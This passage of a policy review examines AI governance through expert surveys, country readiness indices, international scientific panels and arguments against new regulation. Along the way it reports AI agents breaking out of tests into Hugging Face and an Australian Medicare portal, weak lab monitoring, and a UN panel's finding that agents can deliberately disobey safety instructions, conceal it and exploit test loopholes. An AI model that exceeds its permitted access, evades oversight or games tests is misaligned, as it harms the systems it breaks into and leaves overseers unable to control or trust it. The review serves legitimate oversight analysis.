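Containment and monitoring therefore matter more in these tests than for most finished products. The evaluation organisation METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. *The New York Times*, as cited by Stone, reported that OpenAI employees had warned months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not monitoring its tests adequately, and that their warnings were ignored.

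In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) wants Congress to examine systemic failures and use what it learns to establish meaningful regulation. This is a broader task than asking each company to explain its own accident. For example, independent testers have traced three of the breaches to a single testing vendor. An investigator who looked at only one developer might treat the vendor's mistake as bad luck and never ask which other companies used that vendor.

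Stone focuses on the organisations whose systems AI agents break into. Even a company that chooses not to use agents may have to clean up after someone else's. He argues that disclosure must be a legal duty and that victims need a verifiable account of events. He gives OpenAI some credit for publishing a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models and for pausing some work with its most capable models while it checked its controls. Both measures were voluntary, however, and the company could reverse them.

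A defender of the voluntary approach could reply that much of what governments know came from the companies. Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure and published what it found, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in its own review. Heavy penalties might discourage the next company from looking. But the present arrangement can also discourage companies from looking, because a developer that searches its logs and reports a break-in can expect subpoenas, while one that never searches may escape attention unless a victim notices.

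## How do surveyed experts rate governments, and which measures do they trust?

Most experts in recent surveys expect governments to fall behind AI. They have the most confidence in testing models, reporting incidents and letting outsiders check developers' work, and less in international coordination. But researchers have seldom asked experts to grade what governments do now, and some of the most striking figures come from questions about the future.

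### Will governments keep up?

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed foreign policy experts between 30 April and 16 June 2026 and published the results in July. Only 5% believed that domestic institutions were keeping pace with AI, according to Brandt and Segal in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*.

CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, asked how well regulators, courts and similar bodies "in different countries" would have kept pace by 2035. The five answers ranged from "badly lagging" to "broadly keeping pace". An expert who admired the EU's AI Act but expected AI to outpace it by then would have had to choose one of the more negative answers. The other 95% also include anyone who chose the middle option, "neither lagging nor keeping pace", so they did not all predict failure.

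The question came near the end of the survey, and only 237 of CFR's 362 respondents answered every section, so the 5% amounts to about a dozen people. The result shows that optimism was rare among those who finished, but not how they judged any particular government.

More than 80% of respondents also expected international governance to be closer to "fragmented" than to "coherent" in 2035. CFR defined full coherence as all major countries following common, enforced rules. Fragmented rules could still be strict, for instance if the EU, the United States and China each enforced its own demanding law. Brandt and Segal's summary for general readers, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, nevertheless puts these results under the heading "Experts Agree That Governance Is Failing".

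The summary also overstates a result about accidents when it reports that more than 70% of respondents consider a serious AI accident "the most likely trigger for change". CFR listed seven events, including an accident with international repercussions, a binding treaty and a war or acute crisis between the US and China, and asked respondents how far each would shift their estimates if it happened within three years. Over 70% thought that an accident would make governance more coherent, and a similar share thought so of a treaty. These answers don't predict that either event will happen, and CFR did not ask which trigger was most likely.

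The break-ins by AI agents that became public from July 2026 are an early test of the respondents' view. They had international repercussions, but governments responded separately. California, the US Federal Trade Commission and the European Commission each opened an inquiry, and Australia began planning its own law. So far, governments have done more without agreeing on common rules. The respondents may still prove right, since they may have been thinking of an accident that killed people, and six months is a short time for diplomacy.

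Brandt and Segal cite a March 2026 poll in which 74% of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, but the respondents were members of the public, not experts.

### What practitioners say is missing

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), another American think tank, asked 111 national security practitioners and specialists more directly about current weaknesses. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports their answers. Of the respondents, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years.

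IST asked respondents to choose one or more of the most significant gaps in defending against AI threats. The most common choices were speed of response (59%), legal and regulatory frameworks (48%), and coordination between government and companies (38%). One respondent wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Because the question presupposed that there were gaps, the percentages show which problems respondents noticed most, but not how bad each one is.

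The result is still plausible. These are mostly problems of organisation, and the Medicare case was a later example. The Australian prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI's email, and better detection software would not have shortened that delay.

The respondents also wrote more than a thousand answers to open questions. One question from IST asked what the national security community most fails to understand about AI. A group of respondents replied that the government cannot test, evaluate and verify AI systems on its own, and one complained of "no independent capacity for evaluation". They described years of underinvestment and no reliable way to measure what the strongest models can do, so officials have to take suppliers' claims on trust.

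Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list this as a point of consensus, but it rests on optional comments, which they sorted with a language model's help and checked by hand. They do not say how many people made the point. The government also can't lack this capacity entirely, because CAISI, the federal testing body, already evaluates models from leading developers. The complaint is more convincing if it is about scale and independence. CAISI tests commercial models under voluntary agreements, so it depends on developers for access. A military buyer may also need to know how a model behaves inside a weapons system, which is a different question from whether the model is safe to release.

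The paper also overstates how widely respondents shared another concern. Its discussion of the main results says respondents "were clear" that no institution has a mechanism for acting on a warning sign that humans are losing control of AI, but its detailed findings attribute such worries to "a smaller but insistent group".

### Could anyone regain control of an agent?

Only some of the respondents answered IST's question about stopping an agent. It was in an optional section on cybersecurity, which 42 people completed, most of them specialists in that field. IST asked these respondents how sure they were that people could take back control of an AI system once it had gone beyond its intended scope in cyberspace. None was highly confident, and 28% were somewhat confident. Another 26% were not confident or thought it might be impossible. The largest group, 48%, said that it "depends entirely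 on implementation". (The shares add up to slightly more than 100%.)

With 42 respondents, a single answer moves the result by more than two percentage points, so the difference between the 28% and the 26% is meaningless. An operator who has limited an agent's permissions and kept a working stop button is in a much better position than one who has done neither, so the 48% gave roughly the answer that the Five Eyes guidance on agents would suggest and were not being pessimistic. Yet Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite the 48% and the 26% together as evidence that respondents "lacked confidence", and in that passage they omit the 28% and the number of respondents.

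IST asked all respondents the broader question of how likely AI is to operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Because at least half of the respondents put the chance at 33% or lower, the results do not support Tkeshelashvili's statement at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" this would happen. Mauro (2026) records the statement in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*.

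The wide range may partly reflect different readings of the question rather than different views of the risk. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were outside human control in one sense, since OpenAI did not know what they were doing. Someone with such an episode in mind could reasonably answer 75% or more, while someone who pictured an AI that people could never again switch off might answer 5%.

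RAND, an American research organisation, observed what people did in a simulated crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the same exercise over two months from spring 2025. Of the 50 participants across all four runs, 17 were current or former government officials, and the others were analysts at RAND and elsewhere.

Each group spent two hours playing the senior officials who advise the president on national security. They first learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. The scenario then jumped forward a week, and the attackers turned out to be AI agents that no one controlled. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories.

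The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If an AI agent had acted alone, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before it spread further. A government can hardly do both at once, so the participants wanted a faster way to trace AI-driven attacks. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres the attacker might have entered.

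Next they had to work out how to stop the machines, but they did not know which systems were most vulnerable or whether the government could shut them down on a large scale. They would have needed help from the companies that make and run the equipment, some of which are abroad. They also wanted experts who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI model, but many noted that most people with those skills work in the private sector. They thought the United States lacked both a plan for such a crisis and the means to carry one out.

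An exercise like this can't show how likely the crisis is, because its designers decide what happens. The participants also didn't vote on anything. RAND's analysts drew the findings from discussion notes, and they may have been quickest to notice the gaps that the scenario was meant to expose.

Still, later events supported the participants' worry about tracing an attack. Services Australia learned of the June break-in only when OpenAI wrote to it 84 days later. If the agent had done serious damage, Australian officials might have spent much of that time suspecting a foreign government. American agencies have since published ten voluntary practices for control incidents. These would help a laboratory deal with its own agent, but they are not a national emergency plan.

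### The measures they trust

IST also asked its respondents to rate several ways of reducing catastrophic risks from AI, from one (not effective) to five (highly effective). They rated testing and evaluating models highest, followed by technical safeguards.

The report gives two sets of percentages for this question. A summary gives 79% for testing, 74% for technical safeguards and 71% for operational governance. The detailed finding gives 74% for testing and 69% for technical safeguards, counting people who chose four or five. One set may leave out those who answered "unsure", but the report does not explain the difference. The order is the same in both, so the ranking is safer to rely on than the percentages.

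International coordination came last, with 44% in the summary, and opinions varied more on it than on any other item. Yet in the same survey, 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 66% were concerned about the lack of international norms for military AI. Respondents may well think that agreements would be valuable but doubt that rival countries would sign or keep them. CFR's respondents most often named a deal between the United States and China as the most likely route to a binding multilateral agreement, and Brandt and Segal call that "a dim prospect".

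IST's respondents trusted testing, but most did not put safety ahead of the speed of AI development: 38% wanted a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% leaned towards speed. Of the 42 people in the cybersecurity section, 93% favoured some kind of standard for AI-related cyber risks, but no single approach had majority support. Federal minimum rules combined with industry-specific rules were favoured by 36%, while 31% wanted only industry-specific rules and 26% wanted mandatory federal rules for everyone.

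In an older study, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 individual measures that developers could take. The experts said whether they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, weapons of mass destruction, and harmful bias. The ranges in this table run from the risk with the least agreement to the risk with the most.

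| Measure | Experts who agreed that it would work | Something similar in current law |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% | California, New York (from January 2027), the EU |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% | The EU, for models with systemic risk |
| Third-party audit of a model before release | 62–87% | Illinois requires annual audits of developers from 2028 |
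| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% | California |

Legislators have since adopted several measures that the experts favoured, often in narrower form. For example, the experts judged incident reporting that included near misses and security threats, whereas California's law concentrates on critical safety incidents. Their approval of the broader measure does not necessarily extend to the law.

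The experts approved of many measures. At least 91% thought each of the 27 measures technically feasible, though this does not show what any of them would cost. Majorities (51–78%) supported even limits set by an outside body that would force a developer to stop work immediately if a model crossed them, for all four risks. Such broad approval is of limited help to a legislature with time to pass only two or three measures. Uuk and colleagues partly addressed this by asking the experts to choose their preferred combinations, and incident reporting, outside audits and risk assessments before release again did best.

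A more serious limitation is that the study assumed the law would require each measure, companies would carry it out well and competent regulators would oversee it. Many of IST's respondents think these conditions are missing. An outside audit may work very well when a skilled regulator reads the results, but do little when the developer picks a lenient auditor and nobody in government understands the report. The 2024 figures are therefore best read as ratings of the measures under favourable conditions.

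### From 21% to 12%

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tried to estimate how much safer the measures would make people, which none of the results above shows. It was a Delphi study, with three rounds of answers from 272 experts in 37 countries between September and November 2025.

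The survey listed 24 risks, and each expert rated only those they knew about. One was a form of misuse, the deliberate use of AI for cyberattacks and weapons. Experts divided 100 points for each risk among five levels of harm, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", according to how likely each level was over the five years to late 2030. For example, an expert who put 5 points on negligible harm, 15 on minor, 30 on substantial, 30 on severe and 20 on catastrophic would be giving a 20% chance of catastrophe.

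The experts gave estimates for two scenarios. In the first, "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures specific to AI. The average estimate for catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks was 21.0%. In the second, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks, and the average fell by a little over two-fifths, to 12%.

As Saeri and colleagues point out, both figures are averages of what people believe. They are not measured frequencies. An insurer can calculate how often houses in a town flood from records of many houses over many years, but no one has records of many five-year periods with AI as capable as today's, some with new safeguards and some without. Even in 2030, no one will be able to check the figures properly, because a single catastrophe, or none, would be compatible with both 21% and 12%.

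An average can also hide wide disagreement. If eight experts out of ten said 10% and the other two said 65%, the average would be 21%, though nobody gave that figure. Saeri and colleagues report that experts differed sharply over how much weight to put on catastrophe, and they give a range of 15.1% to 27.5% around their average of 21%. The range shows how far the average might move with a different selection of similar experts. It does not mean that the true risk very probably lies within it.

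The survey defined an outcome as "catastrophic" if it caused more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to things such as democracy or privacy. A wave of cyberattacks that killed nobody would therefore count if it cost more than $100 billion. The financial threshold was raised from $10 billion after a trial run because some of the risks already cause more damage than that in a year. The 21% is the estimated chance that AI weapons will cause any of these harms by 2030, not the chance that they will kill a million people.

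The drop to 12% is even harder to interpret, because the second scenario does not specify which measures governments would take. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept it short to avoid steering people towards a particular number, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. One may have pictured DNA suppliers screening every order and another an agency with the power to block dangerous models, so the nine-point drop cannot be attributed to either measure.

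The study also gives three possible reasons why the largest risks fell most. The experts may think those risks are easier to reduce, they may know that work on them has already begun, or the risks may have had more room to fall. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The experts expected ordinary, affordable measures to reduce all 24 risks but eliminate none. This overall pattern is more useful than any single estimate. With those measures, the estimate for AI misalignment, the category closest to agent risk, fell from about 17% to 9%. The estimate for "dangerous capabilities", which covers both misuse and agents acting on their own, fell from 21.5% to 12%. The estimate for companies and countries racing one another fell the most, from about 17% to 7%, which suggests that many experts think rules could restrain the race.

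Saeri and colleagues go further and argue that most frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as unacceptable. To argue this, they treat the averages as real probabilities, which they themselves warn against. But governments have to act on some estimate, and none is better measured. Even if the experts had overestimated the risk tenfold, a 2% chance of a disaster on this scale would justify a good deal of spending on prevention.

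The experts were clearer about who should act, giving the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They gave much less to users and the public, whom they considered the most vulnerable. These answers don't measure how well governments are meeting that responsibility.

### Who answered, and when

| Study | Who took part | When | Backers |
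|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt and Segal (CFR) | 362 people, mainly through CFR's membership | 30 April to 16 June 2026 | Patrick J. McGovern Foundation |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues (IST) | 111 of 350 people invited, all in the US | 30 April to 15 July 2026 | Future of Life Institute |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts, of whom 214 completed all three rounds | September to November 2025 | Commonwealth Bank of Australia |
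| Uuk and colleagues | 76 experts, six of them from industry | 2024 | First three authors worked at the Future of Life Institute |
| Smith and colleagues (RAND) | 50 participants in four groups | Two months from spring 2025 | RAND's own income and gifts from donors, including Open Philanthropy |

None of these groups is a representative sample of experts, and it is hard to say what one would look like. IST found its respondents through professional contacts, who then suggested others. CFR emailed its members and a network of foreign policy institutes. Of the CFR respondents who gave their location, 84% lived in North America. They may know how governments work far better than the average computer scientist does, but their answers are weak evidence of how experts in India or Brazil see their own governments.

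Survey results can depend on who is asked. In CFR's survey, 61% of respondents aged 35 to 49 expected only a few actors to be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over. Those aged 65 and over were the largest age group, so CFR's overall figure of 46% partly reflects the age of its members.

Professional background also affects experts' views. In IST's section on chemical and biological weapons, which 25 people answered, 33% thought AI already meaningfully increases the risk of bioweapons, and another 37% expected it to do so within two or three years. Mauro reports that Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told the launch event that she rarely finds so much agreement among people who build biological AI models or have worked in a laboratory.

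Experts who answer these surveys may differ from those who don't. About a third of the people IST invited completed its survey, and it paid them $150 each. Where Saeri and colleagues could track their invitations, 20% of those invited took part. Someone who thinks the dangers of AI are exaggerated has less reason to spend 40 minutes, or three rounds, answering questions about them. Saeri and colleagues accept that their volunteers may be more worried than other experts. They also note that specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Such bias probably affects risk estimates more than the ranking of measures, since a sceptic and a pessimist could both think testing more useful than a treaty.

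The studies are not fully independent of one another either. The Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely, supported IST's survey and employed three of the 2024 study's authors. Tkeshelashvili is also one of the Delphi study's contributing authors, many of whom served on its panel. There is no sign that any backer changed the results, and IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions. But agreement between two of these surveys is weaker evidence than agreement between surveys run by unconnected groups.

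The surveys are hard to compare because they define catastrophe differently. IST asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, and 26% of its respondents put the chance at 10% or more, while most put it lower. The Delphi panel's average estimates are higher over a much shorter period, but its definition of catastrophe was far easier to meet. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at around 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

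IST also asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. Of the 56 people who gave usable answers to both this question and one about the actual risk, 61% put the actual risk at or above their own limit. That is about 34 of the 111 respondents. Many of those who didn't give usable answers to both said they were too uncertain to set a limit, which is reasonable but likely to be left out of headlines.

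All five studies also came too early to reflect the events of summer 2026. CFR stopped collecting answers on 16 June, two days before OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal. IST stopped on 15 July, six days before OpenAI published its account of the attack on Hugging Face. The incidents have probably made experts less confident that companies can control their agents. But the European Commission gained its enforcement powers in August, and six companies agreed in September to hire outside auditors, so some experts might now rate governments higher. A new survey could avoid much of the earlier vagueness by asking about real cases, such as how well Australia handled the Medicare breach and what would have helped it respond sooner.

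## What do country comparisons and international panels find?

Country comparisons suggest that governments have been quicker to write rules and set up institutions than to test AI systems, check companies' claims or deal with incidents. Two international scientific panels warn that safeguards are falling behind what AI can do, but their mandates stop them from telling governments which laws to pass. This evidence comes mainly from public documents and published research, so it is a partly independent check on the opinion surveys.

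### How the World Internet Conference study scores a country

Qiao and colleagues published the most recent comparison in November 2026 for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. They used public documents, mainly laws and official websites, to assess governance readiness in 24 countries as of 31 August 2026. Thirteen are high-income, eight are upper-middle-income, and only three (Egypt, Ethiopia and India) are poorer.

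The study divides readiness into six dimensions, 22 indicators and 130 yes-or-no questions. Each indicator has five tiers (S, A, B, C and D, from highest to lowest), and each tier requires a particular combination of answers rather than a total number of yes answers. A country in tier S or A has what the study calls "relatively stable arrangements".

The indicator for incident reporting and near-miss sharing has six questions, which produce these tiers:

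| Tier | What the country needs |
|---|---|
| S | An official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, a formal way to pass information on, and a public record of handling a specific incident; also either coverage of near misses or an official response to an incident listed in a public database |
| A | A channel, a legal duty and a record of handling an incident |
| B | A channel, a duty or a way to pass information on; or both a record of handling an incident and a response to a listed one |
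| C | A record of handling an incident or a response to a listed one |
| D | None of these |

The number of countries that collect near misses could be smaller than the study's figure, because a country can get an A without collecting any. A country would get a B for passing a law that requires companies to report AI incidents and opening a website to receive the reports. It would move up to an A once the regulator published an account of how it dealt with one report. The country would then be rated as having "relatively stable arrangements" for near-miss sharing, even if its law ignores near misses and the regulator shares nothing else.

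The scoring also counts a rule only if it explicitly mentions AI. Japan's duty to report breaches of personal data produced some of the best figures on this autumn's cyberattacks, but it earns nothing here because it is a general data protection rule. A "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched, so a government that publishes little may be better prepared than it looks.

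### Strong on institutions, weak on incidents

| Indicator | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Laws, policies and ethical rules | More than half |
| Independent verification and compliance reviews | More than 40% |
| Emergency response and recovery | Around 40% |
| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Fewer than 40% |
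| Agents' permissions, responsibility and traceability | Around a third |
| Warnings and joint exercises across borders | Fewer than 30% |
| Incident reporting and near-miss sharing | Around a quarter |
| Reducing risks and controlling deployment | Around a fifth |

The countries are strongest on institutions and weaker on technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% have stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and many more monitor risks than are ready to respond to them.

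The lowest figure, for deployment control, needs careful reading because a country can reach tier A only if it has suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. A government with strong powers but no reason to use them would get a B at best. This keeps countries from scoring well for laws they haven't used, but it also makes countries that have had no serious incidents look unprepared.

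High-income countries were better prepared overall. Upper-middle-income countries and the poorer group were about equally prepared, but the poorer group had only three countries, too few to conclude much about poorer countries in general.

Qiao Qian of Renmin University, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work. Contributors included staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax, which develop AI models and so have an interest in how strictly governments regulate them. The writing group came almost entirely from Chinese institutions and the conference.

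Qiao and colleagues warn against reading the results as "a judgment or ranking of any country's AI governance capacity". They calculate no overall scores and list countries alphabetically within income groups. Ranking countries by their number of top-tier ratings would give a catalogue of technical standards the same weight as the power to stop a dangerous system.

### Why China can come first or forty-second

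Two other studies do rank countries, with very different results. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) compares 135 countries from a human rights perspective. Norway comes first, followed by Italy and Ireland, while the United States is 27th, Singapore 40th and China 42nd. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) ranks China first and the United States second among 40 countries, and classes both, along with Singapore, as "all-round leaders".

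| | Responsible AI index | AGILE Index | World Internet Conference study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Adams and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues | Qiao and colleagues |
| Countries | 135 | 40 | 24 |
| Evidence up to | September 2025 | March 2025 | August 2026 |
| Main subject | Protection of rights | AI development and governance together | Readiness for frontier AI risks |
| China | 42nd | 1st | No ranking |
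| United States | 27th | 2nd | No ranking |
| Main funders or publisher | Canadian and British public bodies | Chinese national and Beijing city programmes | World Internet Conference |

Most of the difference comes from what each index counts. The AGILE Index averages four equally weighted pillars, one of which is a country's level of AI development, including patents, supercomputers, data centres and private investment. A country can therefore rise in a governance index by building more data centres, without changing any law. Zeng and colleagues say that governance should match a country's level of development, but an average doesn't show whether it does, because strength in AI research can make up for weak rules.

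*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) bases 60% of a country's score on government policy, 10% on the work of civil society groups and 30% on wider conditions such as the rule of law. Safety and security is one of four policy indicators in one of five equally weighted dimensions, so it accounts for 3% of the score before any penalty. Other indicators cover gender equality, workers' rights and low-carbon electricity, among other subjects. These are legitimate concerns, but a country could rank very high even if nobody in its government could test a frontier model.

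The ranking also depends on the method. When Adeleke and colleagues recalculated it with different weights and ways of scaling the data, Norway stayed first, but the United States ranged from 21st to 33rd and China from 40th to 72nd. Removing any single indicator made little difference, while changing the weights had a much larger effect, especially on countries in the middle of the ranking.

A government that investigates AI accidents openly could be rated lower in one of these studies and higher in another. The AGILE Index lowers a country's score for each AI incident that public databases record there, as a sign of exposure to risk. In the World Internet Conference study, a published account of how officials handled an incident can raise a country's tier. Zeng Yi led both studies, so the difference reflects a choice of method more than a disagreement between rival groups.

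Each ranking also places some of its funders high. A Chinese team with Chinese public funding ranked China first, and an index that Britain helped fund ranked Britain seventh. This may be because people tend to choose indicators that reflect what their own institutions value. Neither result shows that anyone manipulated the scores, since both teams published their methods.

### A law on paper

The AGILE Index gives a country 100 points if it has a general AI law in force, 50 if it has only a draft or a law that has not yet taken effect, and 0 otherwise. The score does not depend on whether the law is enforced. Zeng and colleagues describe Norway as enforcing the EU's AI Act, but Norway is not an EU member, and its government was still consulting on a law to adopt the Act when the index came out in July 2025. Even inside the EU, the Commission could not yet enforce frontier developers' duties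 under the Act.

Adams and colleagues hired a researcher in each country to look for evidence that the government had put its policies into effect, such as a budget, a responsible agency or a monitoring system. They found such evidence in 55% of cases where a policy covered one of the index's subjects, and in 45% of such cases in developing countries. The average country scored about 35 out of 100.

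The gap between policy and practice varies by subject as well as by country. In Africa, policies on ethics and sustainability have the widest coverage, but governments have put only about 20% of them into practice, compared with about 66% of policies on labour and skills, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. Skills policies may be easier to carry out because a training course is cheaper and less controversial than an agency that can overrule a ministry.

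Adams and colleagues found credible evidence in 35 of the 135 countries that the state itself had used AI in ways that seriously threaten rights, which can include mass surveillance and social scoring. The index deducts 4% of a country's score for one such system and 10% for four or more, so these deductions can lower a score of 60 only to 54. Adams and colleagues accept that a government responsible for serious abuses may still score fairly well.

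Evidence that a government has acted is better than evidence of a law alone, but it does not show that the action worked. The World Internet Conference study records whether officials have handled a real AI incident, but not how quickly. OpenAI emailed Australia about the Medicare breach ten days after the study's cut-off date. If the email had arrived two weeks earlier, Australia's response could have counted in its favour even though it was slow.

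The data also go out of date quickly. The Responsible AI index covers events only up to September 2025, so EU countries get credit for binding rules on high-risk systems even though the EU has since postponed those rules. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect after the cutoff, in January 2026, which may be one reason South Korea ranks six places below Kyrgyzstan.

### What the scientific panels say about safeguards

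The international panels assess the technology and the evidence about it, but do not grade governments. Bengio and colleagues published the *International AI Safety Report 2026* in February. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly created in 2025, released a preliminary report on 1 July and plans a full one for 2027. The UN panel covers more topics, including jobs, human rights and children's safety.

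The two groups agree that safeguards are inadequate. Bengio and colleagues found that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often exploit loopholes in the tests. They also found that most risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices by law. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. These findings are not fully independent, because Yoshua Bengio chairs the first group and co-chairs the second, and both draw on much of the same research.

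The UN panel examined agents more closely after the attack on Hugging Face and published a brief on 21 September, about two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack. That is very fast for an international scientific body. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) sums up the findings. Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system that had a harmful goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it to. Bengio said that all three were now present in a real system.

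The panel drew two lessons. The immediate one is that basic cybersecurity was neglected, which better containment and monitoring could largely fix. The more serious one is that current training methods can give agents aims of their own and lead them to deliberately disobey safety instructions and hide it. In that case, today's safeguards may stop working once agents can understand and plan around them. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

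The panel concluded that the problem for governments is moving from AI models to AI agents, and that a local failure could spread across organisations and borders. These findings support the complaint that existing laws fit agents poorly.

### What their mandates rule out

Neither group may say what the law should be. Even the government nominees who advised Bengio and colleagues gave only technical feedback. UN India's *AI explained* calls the UN panel's role "scientific rather than regulatory", and the UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* describes the panel's mandate as strictly scientific and non-political.

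At the launch of the preliminary report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). This was his own advice, not a conclusion of the panel. On timing, the panel restated the evidence dilemma, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

The panels show that doing nothing carries a risk, but they do not compare the costs of the alternatives. Someone who accepts all their findings could therefore support licensing, stricter liability or just more research funding.

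The restriction is meant to make it easier for rival governments to accept the same evidence, but it has only partly worked. China is among those that nominated advisers for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but the United States is not. In February 2026, the United States also voted against appointing the UN panel's members. Most of the leading frontier developers are American, so the government with the most influence over them is among the least committed to either panel.

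### When an incident crosses a border

The Medicare breach was international because an agent from OpenAI, an American company, had entered an Australian government portal. None of the three international bodies that might seem suited to such a case could have compelled OpenAI to explain what had happened.

The first is the network of government testing institutes. Ten members founded it in November 2024, including Australia, the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. They compare methods and run joint tests, including tests of agents. The network could help Australia's AI Safety Institute reproduce what the agent did if OpenAI supplied the model. It cannot require a company to hand over logs or stop a test. China is not a founding member, so the network would be less useful if the agent came from a Chinese developer.

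The second is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Governments had less than a week to read the panel's preliminary report before they arrived. The Dialogue is open to every UN member, including countries that have no testing institute and seldom take part in such discussions. That makes it a good place to complain about a company's conduct or start agreeing on common rules. But it meets only once a year, so it cannot manage an emergency, and it has no investigators.

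China proposed the third, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2025 and offered Shanghai as its headquarters. The proposal emphasises access to AI for developing countries and closer alignment of national rules. The organisation could help governments train staff to investigate incidents, but it would not give anyone authority over foreign developers. American companies would also be unlikely to send sensitive security records to an organisation in Shanghai.

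Older and less prominent networks may be more useful in the first few hours. National computer emergency teams can already warn one another about attacks through international groups. Qiao and colleagues suggest adding specialist contacts for AI incidents, agreed response deadlines and rules on when to alert senior officials. They also want countries to hold joint exercises like the World Health Organization's simulated disease outbreak in April 2026. A named contact would have helped in the Medicare case, where OpenAI's warning sat in a public inbox for almost 36 hours.

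None of these bodies can force a company to hand over evidence. Only a state, national or EU authority with legal power over the company can do that. California could serve OpenAI with a subpoena because the company is based there. The European Commission could demand answers because OpenAI sells its models in the EU. The damaged system was in Australia, but the country had no AI law of its own, so it could only ask OpenAI for evidence.

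## Why do some experts advise against new rules?

Experts who advise against new AI rules mostly accept that misuse and agent risk are real. Some think existing law already covers most of the harm, or that nobody yet knows enough about agents to regulate them well. Others expect new rules to do damage by keeping useful tools from defenders, burdening small firms or helping China. Few of them want no law, and several would welcome a light federal statute that replaced state AI laws.

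### Existing law already covers most harm

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In September, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, still argued that existing cyber laws are probably sufficient (Bolt, 2026, *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need*).

Hacking and fraud are illegal whatever tools the offender uses, and American prosecutors imprisoned the man who faked a streamer's voice without needing an AI statute. Laws that aren't specific to AI can also cover careless use. The Cato Institute points out that courts have punished lawyers for filing documents with material invented by AI. Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy arm of a political action committee, would let companies move fast and have courts deal with problems later, according to BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*. One advantage of this approach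 is that courts judge events that have already happened, so they don't have to guess what will go wrong as legislatures do.

Mark Dalton makes a similar argument about the summer's break-ins in *Containment Failure* (2026), written for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He regards them as ordinary security failures that engineers have known for decades how to prevent. OpenAI had turned off safeguards for the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. By its own analysis, the set-up it uses for the public ChatGPT would have made a breakout more than a hundred times less likely. Staff also treated warning signs such as service outages as minor faults, when standard practice would have been to stop the test and find the cause. Dalton concludes that developers need better test environments and more security staff, and that more government oversight bodies would not help.

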